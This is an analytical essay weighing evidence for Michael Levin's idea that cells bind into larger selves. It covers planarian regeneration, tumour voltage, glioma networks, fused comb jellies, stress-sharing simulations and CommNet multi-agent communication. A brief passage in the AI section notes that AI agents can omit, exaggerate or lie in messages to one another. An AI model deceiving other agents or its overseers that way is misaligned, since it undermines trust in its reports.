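Opening a window or turning down the thermostat makes a heated room colder, but the heating counteracts the first change and maintains the second. The two-headed worms resemble the room with the lowered thermostat, since they regrow their second head when they lose it. If this is a setpoint, it belongs to the tissue, because no single cell has a number of heads. The normal-looking worms are even better evidence of a setpoint, because the body they were liable to rebuild differed from the one they had.

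This supports Levin's idea that tissue stores a target, but it is weaker support for his idea that coupling determines how large the target is. With their gap junctions blocked, the cells did not go back to maintaining only themselves. They built an extra head with eyes and a brain, which is at least as large a target as the tail they would normally have built. Levin could reply that the drug closes only some of the channels, which would split the network into a few large regions rather than single cells. That is plausible, but testing the prediction about size would then require a much more thorough separation, which may stop regeneration altogether. *smedinx-11 is a planarian stem cell gap junction* reports that, in another planarian species, silencing one gap junction gene active in the stem cells left the worms unable to regenerate or maintain those cells.

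The second head also has a simpler explanation. Proteins called Wnts promote tail formation, and head tissue makes proteins that inhibit them, including Notum. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* describes this inhibition as allowing a head and brain to form. A wound with a weak Wnt signal therefore tends to grow a head. Petersen and Reddien produced a second head by blocking β-catenin, which relays the Wnt signal inside the cell, without manipulating the gap junctions.

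Nogi and Levin themselves suggested an explanation of this type, in which small molecules that inhibit head formation flow toward the rear through gap junctions. When heptanol stops the flow, they proposed, the rear wound makes a head by default. In support, they found that the effect depended on where a piece came from. On a scale where 100 means that every worm has a complete second head, pieces from the middle of the body scored 26 to 28, pieces from the head or just behind the pharynx scored about 6, and tail pieces scored 0. They concluded that gap junctions carry information about head and tail but do not create it. If so, the result can be explained by the channels delivering a signal, without supposing that they merge the cells into a larger self.

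A chemical gradient can explain why two-headed worms stay two-headed. Each head makes its own inhibitors of tail formation, so a piece cut from the middle has head-promoting tissue on both sides. A gradient is less able to explain Durant's normal-looking worms, whose main head and tail genes showed normal activity, unless those worms had some chemical difference that the team did not detect.

The two accounts are compatible, because a gradient could store the tissue's setpoint, but they differ on what the gap junctions contribute. Later work by Levin's own group gives nerves a larger role. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, built a computer model in which nerves transport the signals that determine head and tail. They tested it with L-shaped cuts that redirected the nerve cords, and concluded that the nervous system directs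 where a head forms. Drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, which nerve cells use as chemical signals, can also produce two-headed or headless worms.

### Heads shaped like another species'

Blocking gap junctions can also change the shape of a head. *Girardia dorotocephala* is a planarian with a pointed head and two long side flaps called auricles. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, cut more than 243 fragments from the region in front of the tail, kept them in the gap junction blocker octanol for three days and let them regrow in water for another seven. Some grew normal heads. Others grew rounded heads like those of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, triangular heads like those of *D. japonica*, or heads with a thick neck and catlike auricles like those of *Polycelis felina*.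 The worms' genes were normal, and fragments kept in plain water always regrew the head of their own species.

The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. The team marked matching points on photographs of the heads and calculated how much the shapes differed after correcting for size and rotation, with zero meaning identical. They stress that the altered heads were closer to the species they resembled than to adult *G. dorotocephala*. But a head may still be unfinished after ten days of growth, so an untreated *G. dorotocephala* head of the same age is a fairer comparison. The paper gives both distances.

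| Altered head looks like | Heads measured | Distance from that species | Distance from adult *G. dorotocephala* | Distance from untreated ten-day regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D. japonica* | 13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| *S. mediterranea* | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| *P. felina* | 5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Only the *P. felina* shape clearly belongs to another species by this measure. The *S. mediterranea* type is slightly closer to a normal ten-day regrowth than to *S. mediterranea*, and it is closest of the three to *D. japonica*, at 0.17. Some of these worms may simply have been slow to finish a normal head. But the worms' brain proportions and stem cell distribution also shifted toward those of the other species, which is evidence against mere delay, although the team examined only four to eight treated animals of each type.

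Within 30 days, the altered heads that were triangular had become indistinguishable from normal *G. dorotocephala* heads, and the rounded ones had become triangular. The tissue corrected its shape without a new injury to start the process. This is good evidence that the worm has a setpoint for its head shape, and that the setpoint survived the three days when octanol impaired communication between the cells.

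Emmons-Bell and colleagues offer a chemical explanation. In their computer model, fixed cells release a substance that repels moving cells, and the moving cells push on an elastic outer boundary. Switching off different fixed cells lets the moving cells escape in different directions, which can produce all four head shapes. The model contains no voltage and no stored picture of a head. But the researchers chose the starting layout and the cells to switch off to produce the four shapes, so the match with real worms shows only that such a mechanism could work.

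### Voltage and tumours in tadpoles

Levin argues that when a cell loses contact with the body and becomes cancerous, its self shrinks in both space and time. The cell treats the rest of the body as an environment to exploit, and the tumour may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year, whereas healthy cells maintain a body for decades. From this he predicts that disrupting communication between cells should trigger cancer and restoring it should suppress cancer. He also predicts that the cause should be spread across the tissue rather than lie in damage to one cell's DNA.

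In 2011 Douglas Blackiston, Levin and colleagues tested this in frog tadpoles by using a drug to open chloride channels in a sparse population of cells, which depolarised them (made their interiors less negative). Pigment cells elsewhere in the body then multiplied, grew long branches and invaded tissues where they do not belong, including blood vessels. The tadpoles had normal genes, and the researchers had added no cancer-causing chemical. This is good evidence that cells can behave as they do in a spreading cancer without DNA damage.

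This result is poor evidence that isolation is the cause. The depolarised cells acted on the pigment cells largely through serotonin, which travels outside cells, so the pigment cells were responding to a signal from elsewhere in the body. Levin reports that chance determines which tadpoles are affected, but that within one tadpole all the pigment cells convert or none do. He presents this as an example of cells deciding as a single unit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have left the collective. Pigment cells also crawl long distances during normal development, so invading other tissue may be a smaller change for them than for most cells.

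Brook Chernet and Levin approached the problem from the opposite direction by injecting frog embryos with human cancer genes, such as a mutated KRAS, which caused tumour-like growths in some of the tadpoles. Cells at these sites were depolarised before the growths became visible. When they also gave the embryos ion channels that hyperpolarised the cells (made their interiors more negative), fewer growths formed, even though the cells still carried the cancer gene. In 2014 they found that hyperpolarising cells far from those carrying the cancer gene also helped, which fits Levin's second prediction well.

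But voltage seems to affect tumours partly through a fairly ordinary chemical. Chernet and Levin traced much of the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that alters which genes are active. A more negative interior draws sodium into the cell, and one transport protein brings butyrate in with it. So the cell could respond to its own voltage even if there were no larger self to rejoin.

In the most direct test, better-connected tissue had more tumours, contrary to Levin's first prediction. Chernet, Levin and Chris Fields altered gap junctions in tadpoles with the KRAS mutation. Disrupting them inside the tumours, in distant healthy tissue, or between the two made tumours less common, and the effect was strongest when the disruption was far from the tumours. Adding extra gap junction protein made tumours more common.

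Other evidence does support the link between cancer and isolation. Many tumour cells have few working gap junctions, and mice that lack one of the main gap junction proteins of the liver develop far more liver tumours. In the 1970s, several laboratories put cells from mouse teratocarcinomas, a malignant kind of teratoma, into early mouse embryos, and some of those cells formed normal tissue in healthy mice. Levin reads such results as cells rejoining a collective, though an embryo also surrounds them with growth factors and other signals unrelated to gap junctions. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin 2024), he adds that planarians resist cancer despite having genomes full of accumulated mutations and large numbers of dividing stem cells. This is hard to explain if mutations alone cause cancer, but nobody has shown that coupling between the cells protects the worms.

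### Tumours that use gap junctions

In 2016 Qing Chen, Joan Massagué and colleagues studied how breast and lung cancers spread to the brains of mice. The cancer cells formed gap junctions with astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that support nerve cells, and sent a small molecule called cGAMP through them. A cell normally makes cGAMP when it detects stray DNA inside it, often a sign of infection. The astrocytes that received cGAMP responded as if they had detected stray DNA themselves and released inflammatory proteins, which helped the cancer cells grow and survive chemotherapy. Drugs that interfered with the gap junctions slowed the tumours.

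The astrocyte responds to the cancer cell's alarm signal as if it had detected the stray DNA itself. This may be the best natural example of owner-wiping, the loss of any mark that a signal came from another cell. Losing this mark seems to make exploitation easier here, although by Levin's argument, cells that share their interiors like this should find it hard to exploit each other.

Gliomas, a group of tumours that start in the brain, can form networks of connected cells. Matthias Osswald, Frank Winkler and colleagues (2015) implanted human glioma cells in mice and watched them for months through a small window in the skull. The cells grew long, thin tubes through the brain and joined many of them with gap junctions, so waves of calcium could travel from cell to cell. Connected cells survived radiation much better than unconnected ones. In patients, tumours with more of these tubes tended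 to be more dangerous.

Winkler's group later found that a small number of glioma cells generate regular pulses of calcium that spread through the network and promote growth. Destroying these cells with a laser impaired the network's communication and killed many other tumour cells, while random damage had much less effect. These tumours are well connected and depend on their connections, so they can't be collections of cells that each act alone.

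### Whether the cancer claim can be refuted

One reply is that a glioma network has left the body's self and formed a rival one. This idea has precedent, since Levin mentioned in 2019 that some biologists see a tumour as an organ of its own, which can take over other cells much as one group of embryonic cells directs another. He also suggested testing it with measures from information theory, which can estimate whether a description of single cells or of the whole tumour better captures what causes what.

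Without such a test, the reply makes the claim untestable, because any level of coupling fits the hypothesis if unconnected tumour cells have shrunk to single-cell selves and connected ones have formed a rival self. To count as a self, a tumour also needs more than connected cells. It should pursue and defend a goal that none of its cells holds. Survival and growth do not qualify, because each tumour cell already pursues both. A better sign would be a tumour that regrew to a particular size or shape after a surgeon removed part of it, and then stopped. A teratoma with a well-formed tooth shows something like this, but gliomas, which keep spreading until they kill the patient, show little sign of it.

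The hypothesis could also be made more specific. Perhaps a tumour needs only to be cut off from its host, however well its own cells are connected to one another. This version predicts that closing gap junctions inside the tumour would harm it, while opening them between the tumour and healthy tissue would restrain it. The glioma results fit the first prediction, but both cases described here contradict the second. Channels between cancer cells and astrocytes helped the cancer, and closing those between tumour and host in tadpoles reduced it.

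A third version looks more promising. The effect of coupling may depend on which signals pass through the channels, so that coupling to healthy, strongly polarised tissue would suppress a tumour while coupling to depolarised tissue would promote one. Chernet, Fields and Levin proposed a similar model to explain their tadpole results. Researchers could test it by measuring the voltages first and then predicting whether added gap junctions will help or harm. But this version gives up the original claim that a cell becomes cancerous because it is cut off. That claim was always testable as a general explanation of cancer, and the evidence from tadpoles, metastases and gliomas counts heavily against it, though it may still be true of some tumours.

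### Comb jellies that fuse

Joining two whole animals tests the hypothesis in the opposite direction. *Rapid physiological integration of fused ctenophores* (Jokura, Anttonen and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment in the sea walnut *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a transparent comb jelly. According to Scientific American, the team first noticed that two injured comb jellies had become one animal with two rear ends by the next day. They then cut pieces from the sides of other comb jellies and placed the injured animals together in pairs. Nine of the ten pairs fused, and they survived for at least three weeks.

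According to Labroots, the two sides of the fused animals moved separately during the first hour, but after two hours 95 percent of their muscle contractions were synchronous. Touching one side made the other contract too. The guts also joined, and food eaten on one side travelled into the other, although the two ends released waste at different times. Jokura and colleagues claim only that some physiological functions become integrated.

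Synchrony shows that signals cross the join quickly enough to coordinate the muscles, so each half now responds to events it could not have detected alone. It does not show that the pair has a goal of its own, because separate objects can also synchronize. Christiaan Huygens found that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam come to swing in time with each other. How the signals cross is also unclear. In young sea walnuts, part of the nerve net consists of nerve cells whose membranes are continuous from one cell to the next. If the nets of two fused animals join in the same way, the connection is even more open than a gap junction, but the nets might equally communicate by releasing chemicals.

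KVIA reports that Mariana Rodriguez-Santiago, one of the researchers, prodded a fused pair of comb jellies and wondered whether it was one individual or two. One way to find out would be to see whether the pair corrects its anatomy. Levin notes that when experimenters graft a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly remodels into a limb, which suits that part of the body. If a fused pair gradually reorganised into one large animal with a single set of organs, it would show the same kind of control. The fused pairs kept duplicate main organs, though three weeks may be too short to tell.

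Another way is to look at how the pair behaves when its halves would orient the body differently. Each comb jelly has an apical organ, which sits at one end of the body, detects gravity and helps direct swimming, and a fused pair has two. Jokura told Advanced Science News that he wants to know which one drives the body at a given time. If the organs point in different directions, experimenters could tilt the animal and see whether it settles into one stable position, then disable each organ in turn. If the pair settled into the position that one organ would produce alone, that half would be steering the other. A position that neither organ would produce alone would be more interesting, but it might still be a stalemate, like two cells with different setpoints pulling against each other.

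## Shared stress signals in simulated tissues

Cells can reach a stalemate even when their setpoints are compatible. For example, a cell in a growing sheet of tissue may sit below its proper place while the cells above it are already where they belong. The misplaced cell works to move up, but its neighbours have nothing to correct, so they stay where they are and block it. The tissue is left with a permanent defect even though every cell's self-correcting loop is working correctly.

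Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, propose that cells escape this trap by leaking stress, the signal that measures how far a cell is from its setpoint. The signal molecules spread from the misplaced cell and raise the stress of the cells around it. Because all the cells of one body use the same molecules, a neighbour cannot tell whether the stress comes from its own position or from another cell's. Either way, it becomes more likely to move, which lets the misplaced cell through. Once that cell reaches its place, it stops producing the signal, and stress falls across the tissue. This requires no altruism, because each cell acts only to lower its own stress, which includes the stress leaked from other cells.

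Shreesha and Levin compare the effect to annealing. Metalworkers heat a metal so its atoms can leave a mediocre arrangement, then cool it slowly so they settle into a better one. Leaked stress would act like heat applied only to the area around a problem.

Levin had already called stress the "glue of agency" in 2022 and tied it to owner-wiping. The idea fills a gap in his argument, because cells that share information do not necessarily share a goal. Leaked stress gives the receiving cell a reason to act as well as information. If this works, it could connect parts of a body that sense and act in different places into one corrective loop.

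Nobody yet knows which molecules would carry the shared stress signal in a real tissue. Shreesha and Levin mention HSP90, a protein that cells make under stress and that is also found outside them. But HSP90 is roughly ninety times too heavy to cross a gap junction, so a neighbouring cell would have to detect it from outside. By Levin's own account, such external signalling keeps self and other distinct.

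Stress also passes between animals that clearly remain separate. The review *The social transmission of stress in animal collectives* suggests that this spread could help a group judge how serious a threat is, much as a school of fish can follow patches of shade although no fish knows where they all are. A fish that picks up its neighbours' alarm responds to things it has not seen, but it can still leave the school. Shared stress therefore isn't enough to merge animals into a single self, and the case for it as a binding mechanism rests mostly on simulations.

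### A scrambled face

Shreesha and Levin simulated an embryo as a square grid of black and white cells. The target was a smiling face, which they chose because it resembles the "electric face", a voltage pattern that appears in frog embryos. Each embryo started as a scrambled version of the target, with the right number of cells of each colour but most of them in the wrong places.

A cell is stressed if its colour is wrong for its square. A cell of the right colour, which Shreesha and Levin call fixed, checks the squares around it. If it finds a stressed black cell there, it broadcasts a signal for a white one, and the signal weakens with distance. A stressed white cell elsewhere then moves towards the strongest signal it receives, swapping places with the cells on its route.

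In hardwired embryos, no cell can move. In embryos without stress sharing, a travelling cell stops permanently when it meets a fixed cell. In embryos with stress sharing, the travelling cell passes its stress to the fixed cell, which opens a temporary passage and lets it through.

Shreesha and Levin evolved each kind of embryo with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. The embryo's genome is its starting layout. In each generation, the cells rearrange themselves, up to a maximum number of swaps, and the program scores the result. It keeps the starting layouts that led to the best 10 percent of results, then refills the population with copies of them with some cells randomly swapped. They ran this ten times for 1,000 generations on each of three grid sizes. A score of 1 means a perfect face, but the scale exaggerates differences near the top, so 0.91 does not mean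 that 91 percent of the cells are right.

| Grid | With sharing | Without sharing | Hardwired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | Reaches the target by about generation 100 | Never reaches it | At or near the target by generation 1,000 |
| 30×30 | Reaches the target by about generation 400 | Levels off near 0.91 | 0.975 at generation 1,000 and still rising |
| 50×50 | Level with hardwired until generation 400, then dips and climbs back | Gains early, then levels off | Does not reach the target |

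On the 30×30 grid, embryos whose cells could move but not share stress ended up worse than hardwired embryos, whose cells could not move. The mobile cells made about 100 swaps before they jammed. Those few swaps improved the score early on, which seems to have weakened selection for better starting layouts, and the layouts hardly improved over the 1,000 generations. The hardwired embryos could improve only through better layouts, and they eventually overtook the others. Competent members that cannot coordinate may therefore do a group more harm than good in the long run.

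Sharing stress did not help at first. At generation 250, all three kinds of embryo scored about the same, even though the sharers used all 4,725 swaps they were allowed. The sharers' starting layouts improved at the same rate as those of the hardwired embryos until about generation 400. The sharers then reached the target, while the others still fell short. Sharing seems to have helped mainly to finish a pattern that mutation had already brought fairly close, perhaps because a thoroughly scrambled embryo needed more swaps than the limit allowed.

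On the 50×50 grid, stress sharing had no clear lead over hardwiring during the run. Shreesha and Levin expect it to pull ahead in a longer run, since the curves look like slower versions of those from the smaller grids, but they lacked the computing power to test this. This is a weakness in the evidence, because a mechanism meant to explain how cells build whole organs should matter most in large groups.

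### What the simulated cells already know

The program checks whether each cell is in the right place and passes the cell the result, which solves much of the problem in advance. No cell stores an image of the face, but the 30×30 face amounts to 900 local instructions. The group's goal is just the sum of the goals the program gives its members, so this is a weak case of a larger self.

The sharing rule also differs from the story about the misplaced cell. In the story, a neighbour that receives stress treats it as its own and becomes restless, whereas in the simulation the fixed neighbour keeps its place and opens a passage for a cell that the program has identified as stressed. Since only stressed cells travel, a rule that let every travelling cell through would produce the same movements without a stress signal. The comparison therefore shows that cells rearrange themselves better when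 others let them pass, but it cannot show that mistaking a neighbour's stress for their own plays any part.

Shreesha and Levin also measured how far away a cell could affect others, which they call its radius of influence. In one embryo with stress sharing, the radius started at 30 squares, the full width of the grid, and shrank to zero by step 85. In one embryo without sharing, it started at 5 squares and reached zero by step 10. They conclude that sharing enlarges the cognitive light cone. But the radius measures the greatest distance at which a moving cell displaced others, and displacing them was not part of the cell's goal. That goal, a square of the right colour, stayed the same size throughout.

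Shreesha and Levin also tested whether an observer could work out the target from the stress alone. They mapped stress in two embryos that shared it, one building the face and the other a thumbs-up. As the thumbs-up took shape, the map's resemblance to the target rose from about 0.53 to just over 0.6, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. For the face, the resemblance fell from about 0.48 to 0.25. Random maps stayed near 0.5 in both cases. They take this as a primitive form of the privacy of minds, since the embryo reaches a goal that an outsider cannot read.

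That claim needs a large qualification, because anyone who could see each cell's colour and its own stress could work out the entire face before any cell moved. There are only two colours, so an unstressed cell already has the right colour for its square and a stressed cell has the wrong one. The target does not show in the stress maps partly because they leave out the colours, and partly because shared stress makes correct cells look misplaced. The loss of ownership in this model therefore misleads the observer, but the cells still respond to the right problem.

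### One neural network in every cell

In an earlier simulation, stress signals do lose any trace of which cell sent them. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated tissue the French flag problem, which the biologist Lewis Wolpert devised to test how identical cells could form an ordered pattern. The tissue starts entirely blue and must form a blue, a white and a red stripe. Each cell's colour depends on its amount of morphogen, a molecule that directs what cells become. A cell is red with fewer than 5 units, white between 5 and 10, and blue above 10.

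Every cell runs a copy of the same small neural network, which sets how much morphogen to send to neighbouring cells and how far to open the cell's gap junctions in each of four directions. The network can also send a stress molecule or one that reduces stress. Once a molecule is inside a cell, the network has no information about where it came from. The stress molecule has no built-in meaning, so the network can use it as a measure of error, use it for something else or ignore it.

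Each cell starts with 70 units of energy and loses 0.8 at every step, so a cell that gained none would die after about 88 steps. The energy a cell gains depends on how close its whole stripe is to the target. A cell of the right colour can therefore run out of energy because distant cells are the wrong colour, and no cell can easily detect whether its own actions helped. Machine learning researchers call this difficulty credit assignment. An evolutionary algorithm improved the network over 250 generations of 350 candidates, scoring each tissue on its first 100 steps.

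Pio-Lopez and colleagues focused on one evolved tissue, which they considered the most lifelike because stress had become a useful signal in it. It reached an average of 94.4 ± 0.84 percent of the target over 20 runs. In the run they describe in detail, stress began to climb at about step 55. By step 90, it had nearly vanished and the flag was complete except for four wrong cells out of what must have been 81.

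The tissue could also return to its target after some damage it had not encountered during evolution. At step 110 the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white, and the cells made the stripe red again within ten steps. A few blue cells then appeared in the white stripe, but by step 200 the tissue was back to its earlier score. When the researchers turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue died. It also did worse when its cells started with random colours.

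### Late changes in the simulation and in flatworms

When Pio-Lopez and colleagues ran the tissue for 1,000 steps, ten times longer than during its evolution, it changed again without outside disturbance. In one run, stress rose at steps 285, 322, 395 and 896. Each time, the pattern had drifted from the flag, and the cells then brought it back. That run finished at 96.3 percent, but the average over 20 runs was 87.7 percent, with a wide spread.

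They took this as a prediction that real tissue might also remodel itself long after it seemed finished. To test it, they treated freshly cut flatworm fragments for three days with U0126, a drug that blocks one of the signalling pathways in regeneration. The fragments healed into headless worms, which biologists had assumed were stable. Of 181 such worms, 22 percent changed shape at least four weeks after the cut, with no new injury. Most of these grew a normal head, some as late as 18 weeks. Others grew a head at the rear after splitting in two, or produced odd outgrowths.

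The worms are good evidence that a body can retain a setpoint for weeks while its shape is wrong, but much weaker evidence for the simulation. The simulated tissue drifted away from a nearly correct pattern and returned to it, whereas the worms were stuck in an abnormal form and some escaped it. Both cases involve a sudden change after a quiet period, but many mechanisms could produce that, and the researchers did not measure a stress signal in the worms.

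### Turning the stress off

In the featured tissue, stress worked as a signal between cells. When Pio-Lopez and colleagues held it at zero throughout the tissue's life, the tissue reached only 67.3 ± 2.8 percent of the target, and in the run they describe, the cells where the red stripe belonged died at step 99. When stress could vary, a cell's stress predicted its neighbours' next colours much better than its own next colour, according to transfer entropy, a measure of information flow.

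But the featured tissue was an exception. When the researchers repeated the test on ten evolved tissues that had all solved the problem, only this one depended on stress. Three of the others did better without it, and the average score across all ten fell slightly, from 93 percent to 91.5. The cells could have evolved to bind through stress, but most of the tissues evolved other ways to bind them.

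To support their case for stress, Pio-Lopez and colleagues tried a harder task in which the target changed at step 60. The stress-dependent tissue scored 89.2 percent, while the other nine averaged 73 percent, a difference they report as statistically significant. But only one tissue used stress, and its score was less than one standard deviation above the average of the others, so at least one or two of the nine probably did about as well. A general claim about stress would require testing many tissues that depend on it.

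It is also hard to tell what binds the other tissues. Their cells have the same neural network, exchange molecules through gap junctions and earn energy according to how well their stripe is doing. Each network also receives the size of its cell's patch of same-coloured cells, and the percentage by which that size differs from the size of a proper stripe. The program supplies these figures, but a real cell would have to work them out from its neighbours, and how it does so is much of what a theory of binding has to explain. Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe no tests in which they removed the size error, the gap junctions or the group reward.

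A small change to the simulation would test whether the loss of ownership matters. The network could receive separate readings for the cell's own stress and for stress from outside. If tissues that evolved with both readings were no better or worse at building and repairing the flag, then the effect of stress would not depend on confusion about its source.

### A signal for the whole group's error

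The size reading suggests a different explanation of what binds cells together. Perhaps cells cooperate because each one receives a signal about how far the whole group is from its target, whether or not it mistakes that signal for its own. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues for this view. It defines a virtual governor as the goal implicit in the signals that coordinate a group. Members don't have to know or endorse this goal to serve it, because the signals make whatever reduces their own stress reduce the group's as well.

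The name comes from electricity grids. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency of the current falls across the whole grid. Suppose three power stations add 100, 200 and 300 megawatts for each hertz the frequency falls, and demand jumps by 60 megawatts. Together they add 600 megawatts per hertz, so the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, and the stations balance the grid by supplying an extra 10, 20 and 30 megawatts. Each station responds to the frequency alone, without information about the total demand or what the other stations are doing.

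According to the preprint, prices work similarly. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less and producers make more, although few of them know what caused the shortage. In tissue, the corresponding signal would be the pattern of voltages across the cells.

A shared signal can coordinate members without owner-wiping. A power station cannot tell from the grid frequency which customer switched on a furnace, but its meters show exactly how much power it is contributing, and it still responds to the frequency. The signal has to track the error of the whole, and the members have to react in the direction that reduces that error. The simulation by Pio-Lopez and colleagues fits this description rather well, since both the size error and the shared energy give each cell information about its group.

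The preprint goes too far in claiming that this is the only way decentralised groups can align. A building with a thermostat in every room keeps a steady average temperature, though no room receives a signal about the average. The same is true of Shreesha and Levin's simulated face, where each cell receives information only about its own square. When the group's target is a sum of local targets, local corrections are enough. A signal about the whole is needed only when members cannot judge their own part separately, as with the number of fingers on a hand or the balance of a power grid.

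The preprint also draws on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that if people rank three or more options, no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking, unless it follows one person's ranking. That person is called the "dictator", and the preprint compares the virtual governor to a dictator spread across the signals. But Arrow's dictator is one of the voters. Applied to cells, the theorem would suggest either that one cell's preferences determine the group's or that the group has no consistent preferences, and neither would support the idea of a governor spread across the signals.

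A more serious problem is that the term "virtual governor" is too broad. The preprint's examples include the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere and the algorithm running on a computer. A sphere has no setpoint and corrects nothing, so having a virtual governor does not show that a system is a self. Even the grid, which balances supply and demand as a whole, is a doubtful case. Engineers designed its control machinery and built the target frequency into each participating station's controls, and a central operator usually finishes the correction after the first automatic response.

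For a tissue, the account makes a testable prediction. If experimenters falsify the shared signal but leave the connections between cells intact, the whole group should work toward the wrong target. Flatworms that grow one or two heads depending on their voltage pattern fit this prediction, but they fit Levin's original account equally well, because the voltage pattern holds the setpoint in both.

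The preprint extends the argument to AI, predicting that artificial agents will align with whatever goals are implicit in the markets and institutions they join. That may well happen, and it would matter for safety, but it would not make the agents one self, just as people who all buy less bread when its price rises do not become one self.

### Switching at the same moment

A group may also fail to respond because its members act at different times. Tissot, Levin and colleagues, in *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, built a computer model of very simple agents that each choose whichever of two actions reduces their stress. They then added positive feedback on the timing of these responses, an effect they compare to the way weakly connected oscillators synchronize. Groups of agents quite suddenly began to respond to outside stress as single units, choosing between two actions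 as each agent had before, and became measurably better at solving problems.

A small example, separate from their model, shows why timing can have such a large effect. Ten cells are all in state A. Conditions change, and being in A now gives each cell 3 units of stress. Each cell also gets 1 unit for every other cell in a different state. If one cell switches to state B alone, it escapes the 3 units but differs from nine others, so its stress rises from 3 to 9 and it switches back. So all ten stay in A, although they would have no stress if they switched to B together.

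If three cells switch together, each has a stress of 7 and could lower it to 5 by going back, so the attempt fails. If five switch together, each has a stress of 5 and would have 7 if it went back. The five cells still in A have a stress of 8, which any of them can cut to 4 by switching too, so all ten are soon in B. The group starts responding to its surroundings once enough members switch together. Throughout, every cell can distinguish exactly which part of its stress comes from its neighbours.

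*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) gives the reasoning behind this approach. Watson, who also worked on the synchronisation model, measures the agency of a whole by how well it resolves conflicts between its parts. A whole has more agency than its parts combined if it can accept a short-term loss to reach a better state later. The ten cells need something like this ability, because each gets stuck when it never takes a step that worsens its own position.

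The timing account has the advantage of requiring no shared interior, common store of memory or signal about the whole group's error. But it does not adequately explain group goals. In the example, the group only reached B, a state in which every cell would have been better off from the start. The agents in the model also reduce their own stress, and a group that does the same on a larger scale does not obviously have a goal of its own.

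Stronger coupling can also make a group less responsive. *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations* (2015) describes simulated swarms in which each member follows its neighbours. Beyond a certain number of neighbours, the swarm responded less well to a threat. Heavy connection does not cause the same problem when a group only has to reach agreement. A simple model of collective decisions gave a similar result. The ten-cell example suggests one reason. If a hundred cells are all connected to one another and face the same 3 units of outside stress, fifty must switch at once for the change to last, so the group does not respond to a threat that reaches only a few cells. If the hundred cells form separate clusters of ten, five are still enough to switch their own cluster.

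## Message passing between AI agents

Message passing here means sending something that the sender has composed. An AI agent can therefore leave things out of a message, exaggerate or lie. The receiver usually knows who sent the message and is free to doubt it. In Shreesha and Levin's account, by contrast, a misplaced cell leaks its stress automatically.

A message between AI agents is more like a hormone than an ion crossing a gap junction. It arrives from outside, as insulin does, and the receiving agent can check it, ignore it or refuse the request. Unlike insulin, it can also include its sender's name.

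Ordinary messages therefore don't hide where a signal came from. They do let an agent respond to events it never observed. But exchanging messages is not enough to give a group its own goal. Two people playing chess by post, for example, send each other messages for months while wanting opposite results.

### Averaged messages in CommNet

Computer scientists had built a system that strips the sender from each message well before language-model agents became common. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which agents exchange lists of numbers and learn during training what to put in them. Each agent j has an internal vector h_j and an incoming message c_j. In each round of communication, both change:

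new h_j = f(h_j, c_j)

new c_j = (sum of the new h_k of every other agent k) / (J − 1)

J is the number of agents, and f is a small neural network whose weights all agents share. In each round, an agent uses f to combine its own state with what it has received, then receives the average of the other agents' new states. After a few rounds, usually two in the simplest version, it chooses an action.

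Suppose agents 2 and 3 have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), and agent 1 receives their average, (2, 1). Agent 1 would receive the same average if agents 2 and 3 swapped vectors, so it can't tell from the average alone who sent which vector. But if agent 2 always writes in the first position and agent 3 always writes in the second, agent 1 can double the average to recover both messages and identify their senders.

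CommNet's agents appear to have learned to do something like this. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers. Each agent could see only its own ID number. With CommNet, the agents pulled 94 percent of the levers on average after learning from reward alone, and 99 percent after training on a correct solution, which assigned levers in order of ID number. Agents that could not communicate averaged 59 percent, a weak baseline because pulling levers at random would average 67 percent. In the agents trained on the correct solution, the internal vectors varied smoothly with ID number, which suggested to Sukhbaatar and colleagues that the agents were communicating their IDs. Unlike a calcium ion, an agent's message can identify its sender. The task requires agents to tell each other apart, so training restored the identifying information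 that averaging had removed.

Two harder tests compared CommNet with other ways of connecting agents. In the first, up to ten cars had to cross a junction without colliding, and each could see only the squares next to it. In the second, a team of five fought five simple bots.

| Type of control | Junction failures (%), simple network | Junction failures (%), network with memory | Combat wins (%), simple network | Combat wins (%), network with memory |
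|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 20.6 | 9.4 | 34.2 | 44.3 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 | 4.8 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8 | 8.4 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommNet | 2.2 | 1.6 | 44.5 | 49.5 |

CommNet did best in every column, but its lead in combat is uncertain because its results there varied by about 13 points between training runs. It also let the cars respond to much more, and they got through without a collision 90 percent of the time even when they could see nothing around them.

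Anonymity cannot explain CommNet's advantage, because the agents with discrete symbols also receive messages without senders. With the simple network, they still failed at the junction about seven times as often as CommNet. The fully connected controller also did much worse than CommNet. It is one large network in which each agent's input has a fixed place, so the source is always identifiable. But it is a weaker comparison because it also has to learn separately what to do with each position, whereas CommNet applies anything it learns from one agent to all of them.

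A more likely explanation is that CommNet's messages are easier to train. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) explains that training errors can pass backwards through CommNet's channel, so correcting a receiver's mistake also changes how the other agents write their messages. This feedback connects the agents more closely during training than the messages do afterwards.

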